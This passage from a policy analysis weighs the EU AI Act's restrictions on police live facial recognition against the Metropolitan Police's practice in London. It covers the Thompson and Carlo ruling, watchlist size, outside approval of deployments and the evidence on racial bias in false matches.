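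European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, warns that the exceptions may legitimise live facial recognition. A police force that had never used it and had no clear power to do so could now point to a list of approved purposes and ask its government for an enabling law. It is hard to say whether the same would happen in Britain. The Met already scans millions of faces a year, so a law as strict as the EU's could reduce that number, even with generous exceptions. But the Home Office wants a new law partly to give police the confidence to use the technology much more, which is close to what EDRi fears.

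If the government allows LFR anyway, Statewatch wants an independent body to approve or refuse each request and publish yearly figures on its decisions. In practice this would be similar to Liberty's scheme. But Liberty thinks the EU's conditions generally strike the right balance, while Statewatch considers any conditions a second-best option that would not give adequate protection.

### What the EU bans and what British law covers

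The common claims that the EU has banned facial recognition and that Britain has no law on it are both false, though each is an exaggeration of something true.

The EU's ban covers only live identification by police and has exceptions, which specialists sometimes describe incompletely. Big Brother Watch writes at one point as if EU police could use LFR only to look for suspects, which omits missing people, victims and imminent threats. Gikay writes that the Act allows police to use LFR for serious crimes such as terrorism, but does not mention there that the country must first pass an enabling law or that police normally need approval for each use.

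Statewatch calls facial recognition in Britain "largely unregulated". The ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) supports responsible use by police and argues that data protection law must remain central to any new framework. The Bridges case showed that general laws such as data protection law bind the police, but England and Wales have no statute written for LFR.

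The planned law will not apply in Scotland, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition*. Scottish police have not yet used LFR, but they already have a statutory code of practice, approved by the Scottish Parliament in 2022, that covers biometric data, including images.

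## Where the commentators disagree, and the evidence on each point

### Which offences justify scanning a crowd?

The Met's policy lets officers scan crowds for people suspected of offences, many of which are not in Annex II of the AI Act. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the High Court judgment that upheld the policy, lists eleven types of offence that can put a suspect on the watchlist for a crime hotspot. They include theft, fraud, criminal damage, drugs and immigration offences as well as terrorism and kidnap. Officers pick the types that are common in the area. They may also add anyone wanted by the courts, whatever the offence and even if the person has no connection with the area.

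The Met's headline figures, as Biometric Update reports them, do not show how many of its arrests would pass the Act's offence test. The figures mostly group arrests by which authority wanted the person, and the category of violence against women and girls includes some offences listed in Annex II and some that are not.

As a rough upper limit, 136 of the 173 arrests in the Croydon pilot, or 79 per cent, could pass the Annex II test. The other 37 were for breaching court-imposed conditions, according to UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders*, and that is not an Annex II offence. The true share must be lower, since the Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon* also mentions burglary and possession of an offensive weapon, neither of which is on the list. The Act's requirement of a specific target would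 probably have ruled out nearly all of these arrests anyway.

Whether that would be a loss depends on the case. The Metropolitan Police's *Arrest landmark for Met officers using live facial recognition* describes the arrest of a suspect in a machete robbery that left the victim with life-changing injuries, and armed robbery is in Annex II. It also reports a two-year sentence for a 73-year-old man who had breached a sexual offences prevention order and was carrying an offensive weapon. Neither offence is in Annex II, but most people would presumably want police to find him.

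Holgate and Farbey's reasoning helps the case for a long watchlist. If a list can lawfully be used to find some people, they reason, adding other names does not intrude any further on innocent passers-by, because the cameras scan the same faces either way. That is right about the scan, but the number of false alerts rises roughly in line with the length of the list. A longer list also makes more deployments look worthwhile, and some of the extra names belong to people whom police only want to check. Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* says that most of the people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest.

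In a Home Office survey of 3,920 people, support for live use ranged from 88–89 per cent for terrorism and murder to 56 per cent for antisocial behaviour. Support was lower for less serious offences, but a majority still supported LFR for offences far below anything in Annex II. Campaigners who want the EU's list therefore cannot easily claim that the public wants it too. They can reply that rights exist partly to protect people from what a majority would accept. It is also easier to support the abstract idea of catching an offender than the checking of about 3,300 people for each arrest.

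Smaller discussions have produced more conditional support. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports discussions among 30 people, who were police officers, community representatives and academics. The three groups that rated live facial recognition all considered it a medium risk, meaning police should use it only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. Half the participants were police and most of the rest already worked on racial bias, so they do not represent the public.

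People arguing about this trade-off would be much better informed if the Met published the offence behind every arrest, including arrests on court warrants, and the outcome of each case.

### Who should approve a deployment?

The case that Holgate and Farbey decided began on 23 February 2024, when cameras near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer who works to keep young people away from violence, with a picture of his brother. A court had issued a warrant for the brother, who had allegedly breached bail after seriously injuring Thompson. Officers doubted they had the right man, but they questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. A passport photo on his phone helped confirm who he was. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* says the stop lasted over 20 minutes and the Met later paid him a settlement.

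Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Met to court that May. After the force rewrote its policy in September 2024, they challenged the new version. They argued that the policy left officers too free to choose where to put the cameras. Under human rights law, the rules for interfering with privacy must be clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. Thompson and Carlo did not argue that LFR was unlawful in principle, or that the Met's use of it was disproportionate.

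The policy allows LFR at crime hotspots, to protect events or critical infrastructure, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be at a particular place. The claimants concentrated on hotspots, which are areas 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the speed at which it is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command. Their expert, Martin Utley, estimated that hotspots and the routes into them covered 85 per cent of London, or 62 per cent counting only roads and paths. The Met estimated that hotspots covered 25 per cent of the city, or 7.6 per cent after leaving out rivers, private buildings and other places where it could not put cameras.

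The judges refused to admit Utley's reports. They saw no link between how much of London a policy covers and whether it is lawful. A policy could cover most of the city and still make clear what officers may do. In their view, the Met's rules on why, where and for whom it may use LFR fit together, and an authorising officer must also find each deployment proportionate. The officer must refuse if a less intrusive method would achieve the same thing. The judges dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026.

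The Commissioner said the ruling confirmed that the Met was right to use the technology, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. The judges ruled on a narrower question and expressly declined to consider the merits of live facial recognition. William Page, who teaches at Birmingham Law School, points out that they did not rule on whether the Met's deployments are necessary. They also left open whether the Met chooses locations in a discriminatory way, which they found the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted". They did not decide how the policy would apply to permanent cameras, which matters more now that the Met is installing them in the West End.

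Thompson said he would seek to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal. The Court of Appeal does not yet appear to have decided whether to hear the case.

The judges said little about whether police should approve their own deployments. The claimants did not propose any specific safeguard that the policy lacked, so the judges had no reason to consider outside approval. They were satisfied that a written application, a senior officer's decision and a chain of command prevent arbitrary choices. Liberty has a different objection, that an officer can follow clear rules conscientiously and still give too much weight to what the force wants.

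Some of the judges' reasoning counts against Liberty's comparison with surveillance warrants. They consider LFR less intrusive than bugging, partly because the police have no interest in the passers-by it scans. In the Bridges case, the Court of Appeal called the effect on a passer-by negligible, and held that the number of other people affected in the same way did not give it more weight. If that is right, scanning 20,000 people is not much like bugging one. But under the Met's own policy, a deployment is less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects, so whoever approves it has to consider how many people it will affect, even if a court would not.

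An outside authority would probably be most useful for questioning the watchlist. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which intervened in the case, analysed 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025. The average watchlist had 15,537 names, and the system correctly identified 0.06 per cent of them, or about nine people per deployment. A judge might well ask why police needed the other 15,500 names at that location. Holgate and Farbey accepted that the Met may have used the same list in different places, but did not rule on this because the claimants had not included it in their formal case.

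Webster and Gikay take a middle position. In *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, Webster (2026) proposes that an independent regulator approve high-risk uses in advance. Gikay would keep internal approval for most deployments and add outside approval for specified types. Under both proposals, someone would still have to make the difficult decision about which deployments count as high-risk. If ordinary high-street deployments did not count as high-risk, the Met could carry on much as it does now.

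It would be fairly easy to test how much difference outside approval would make. A retired judge could review a sample of the standard forms on which the Met records its reasons for each deployment, including any that senior officers rejected, and say which deployments they would have allowed. If the judge agreed with nearly all the decisions, outside approval would mostly add delay. If not, Liberty would have much stronger evidence for outside approval than its analogy with warrants.

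### Is the system accurate and fair enough?

Most of the argument about racial bias goes back to one experiment. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested the Met's software for the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute. In the summer of 2022, 405 volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, among crowds totalling about 130,000 people. The NPL later compared the footage with 178,000 custody images, a list about ten times as long as the Met's. None of the volunteers was on that list, so any match with a volunteer was false.

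The experiment was smaller than the size of the crowd suggests. The NPL counted only the volunteers, who made about 4,000 passes between them, and ignored matches in the crowd because it could not tell which were correct. The table gives the number of volunteers with at least one false match. Its last column comes from a separate run with the volunteers on the watchlist and shows how often the system recognised them.

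| Match threshold | Black (111 volunteers) | Asian (98) | White (170) | Correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 22 | 8 | 3 | 94% |
| 0.58 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 88% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 85% |
| 0.62 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 82% |
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 79% |

At a threshold of 0.56, the system falsely matched a fifth of the Black volunteers and fewer than one in fifty of the white ones. At 0.60 and above, the numbers were too small for the difference to be statistically significant, and Mansfield recommended that police stay in that range. Gikay is therefore not quite right that the NPL recommended 0.64. The Met used 0.60 until June 2024 and has used 0.64 since late July of that year. At this stricter setting, the system misses about a fifth of the people it should recognise.

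Big Brother Watch (2023) took the study to confirm significant race and sex biases that police can reduce by changing the settings. The table supports this for race at the lower thresholds. The claim about sex is wrong, since the system falsely matched almost equal numbers of men and women at those thresholds and recognised both about equally well.

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, two academics who have studied the Met's use of LFR for years, dispute the claim that the system is unbiased at a threshold of 0.64. In a passage of their book that Gikay quotes, they argue that the NPL found no bias at that setting only because it found no false matches at all. Gikay replies that the gap in false matches between Black and white volunteers shrank steadily as the threshold rose, from 22 against 3 to none for either group. He thinks it is reasonable to conclude that the system works well at 0.64, and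 unrealistic to demand testing until no bias remains.

Fussey and Murray are right about the limits of what the test could detect. Checking 4,000 passes against 178,000 images takes about 700 million comparisons, as many as the Met would make by scanning about 42,000 people against a list of 17,000. The Met reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year, or at most one in 250,000. At that rate, a test of this size would most likely produce no false matches, even if everyone the system wrongly flagged in London were Black.

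Gikay's trend also shows less than he suggests. The number of false matches fell greatly as the threshold rose, but there is no sign that the proportion involving Black volunteers fell with it. Black volunteers were 22 of the 33 people falsely matched at 0.56, 11 of 15 at 0.58, four of six at 0.60 and the only one at 0.62. In a companion test with still photographs, the only volunteer with a false match above 0.64 was a Black woman.

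Figures from London's streets are consistent with this. Between January and early September 2024, mostly at the lower threshold, there was one false alert for every 33,435 faces. There were no false alerts in the rest of 2024, and 12 between January and 10 October 2025. The BBC reported that eight of the ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. If 30 per cent of passers-by had been Black and the system was equally likely to falsely flag people of any race, the chance of eight or more would be about one in 600. Even if half had been Black, it would be only about one in 20. Nobody knows the true proportion, because the system deletes the faces it does not match. The watchlist also affects the result, because a Black passer-by has more chances of a false match if many people on the list are Black.

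Gikay considers any disparity in such small numbers negligible. The system does well, and better than the NPL's estimates suggested it would, if fairness means that very few people of any race suffer a mistake. The evidence suggests that it fails if fairness also requires that mistakes not fall mainly on one group, though ten cases are not many. Thompson's stop also shows that the harm a mistake does depends on how officers act, because they suspected that the software was wrong and threatened him with arrest anyway.

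A larger test could resolve the factual part of this disagreement. To expect ten false matches at a threshold of 0.64, the NPL would need about sixty times as many comparisons. It could do this cheaply by comparing large sets of existing photographs instead of sending more volunteers past cameras. So far it has reused the same data to test another company's software, according to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*. Reusing the data allows a fair comparison between products, but the sample is still too small.

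### Do the EU's exceptions restrain police in practice?

British commentators have much less evidence on the EU AI Act than on the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition in London. Liberty treats the Act's conditions as real limits, while Statewatch expects police to get around them. Both rely mainly on the text of the Act.

The usual examples, such as Germany, prove little. Gikay wrote in September 2025 that Germany had used LFR against serious crime, but gave no police force, date or legal basis. The ban applied only from February 2025, and any later use would have been lawful only under a German enabling law and for one of the permitted purposes. The German police could therefore have complied with the ban, broken it or acted before it applied. Carlo tried to put evidence about Germany and Sweden before the High Court, but the judges ruled it irrelevant to whether the Met's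 policy was clear enough.

Hungary's law on identifying people at LGBTQ+ events will be a better test of the safeguards. If Hungarian police can use the law for years without consequences, Statewatch's doubts about them will look justified.

Big Brother Watch counts 4.2 million faces scanned in London in 2025 and says that no other European capital scanned as many. The Met's own figure is more than three million. The Act may be holding police back elsewhere, but neither total shows this. Many European forces may already have lacked the power to use LFR, or avoided it because of data protection law. To test the Act's effect, one would need to compare the same countries before and after February 2025.

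The Act's reporting rules should eventually produce some of this evidence. The European Commission should be able to list the countries that allow LFR and the purposes they chose, and to report each year how often police use it. The number of requests that judges refuse would be more revealing, though a low number could mean either that police ask only in strong cases or that judges approve requests without scrutiny.
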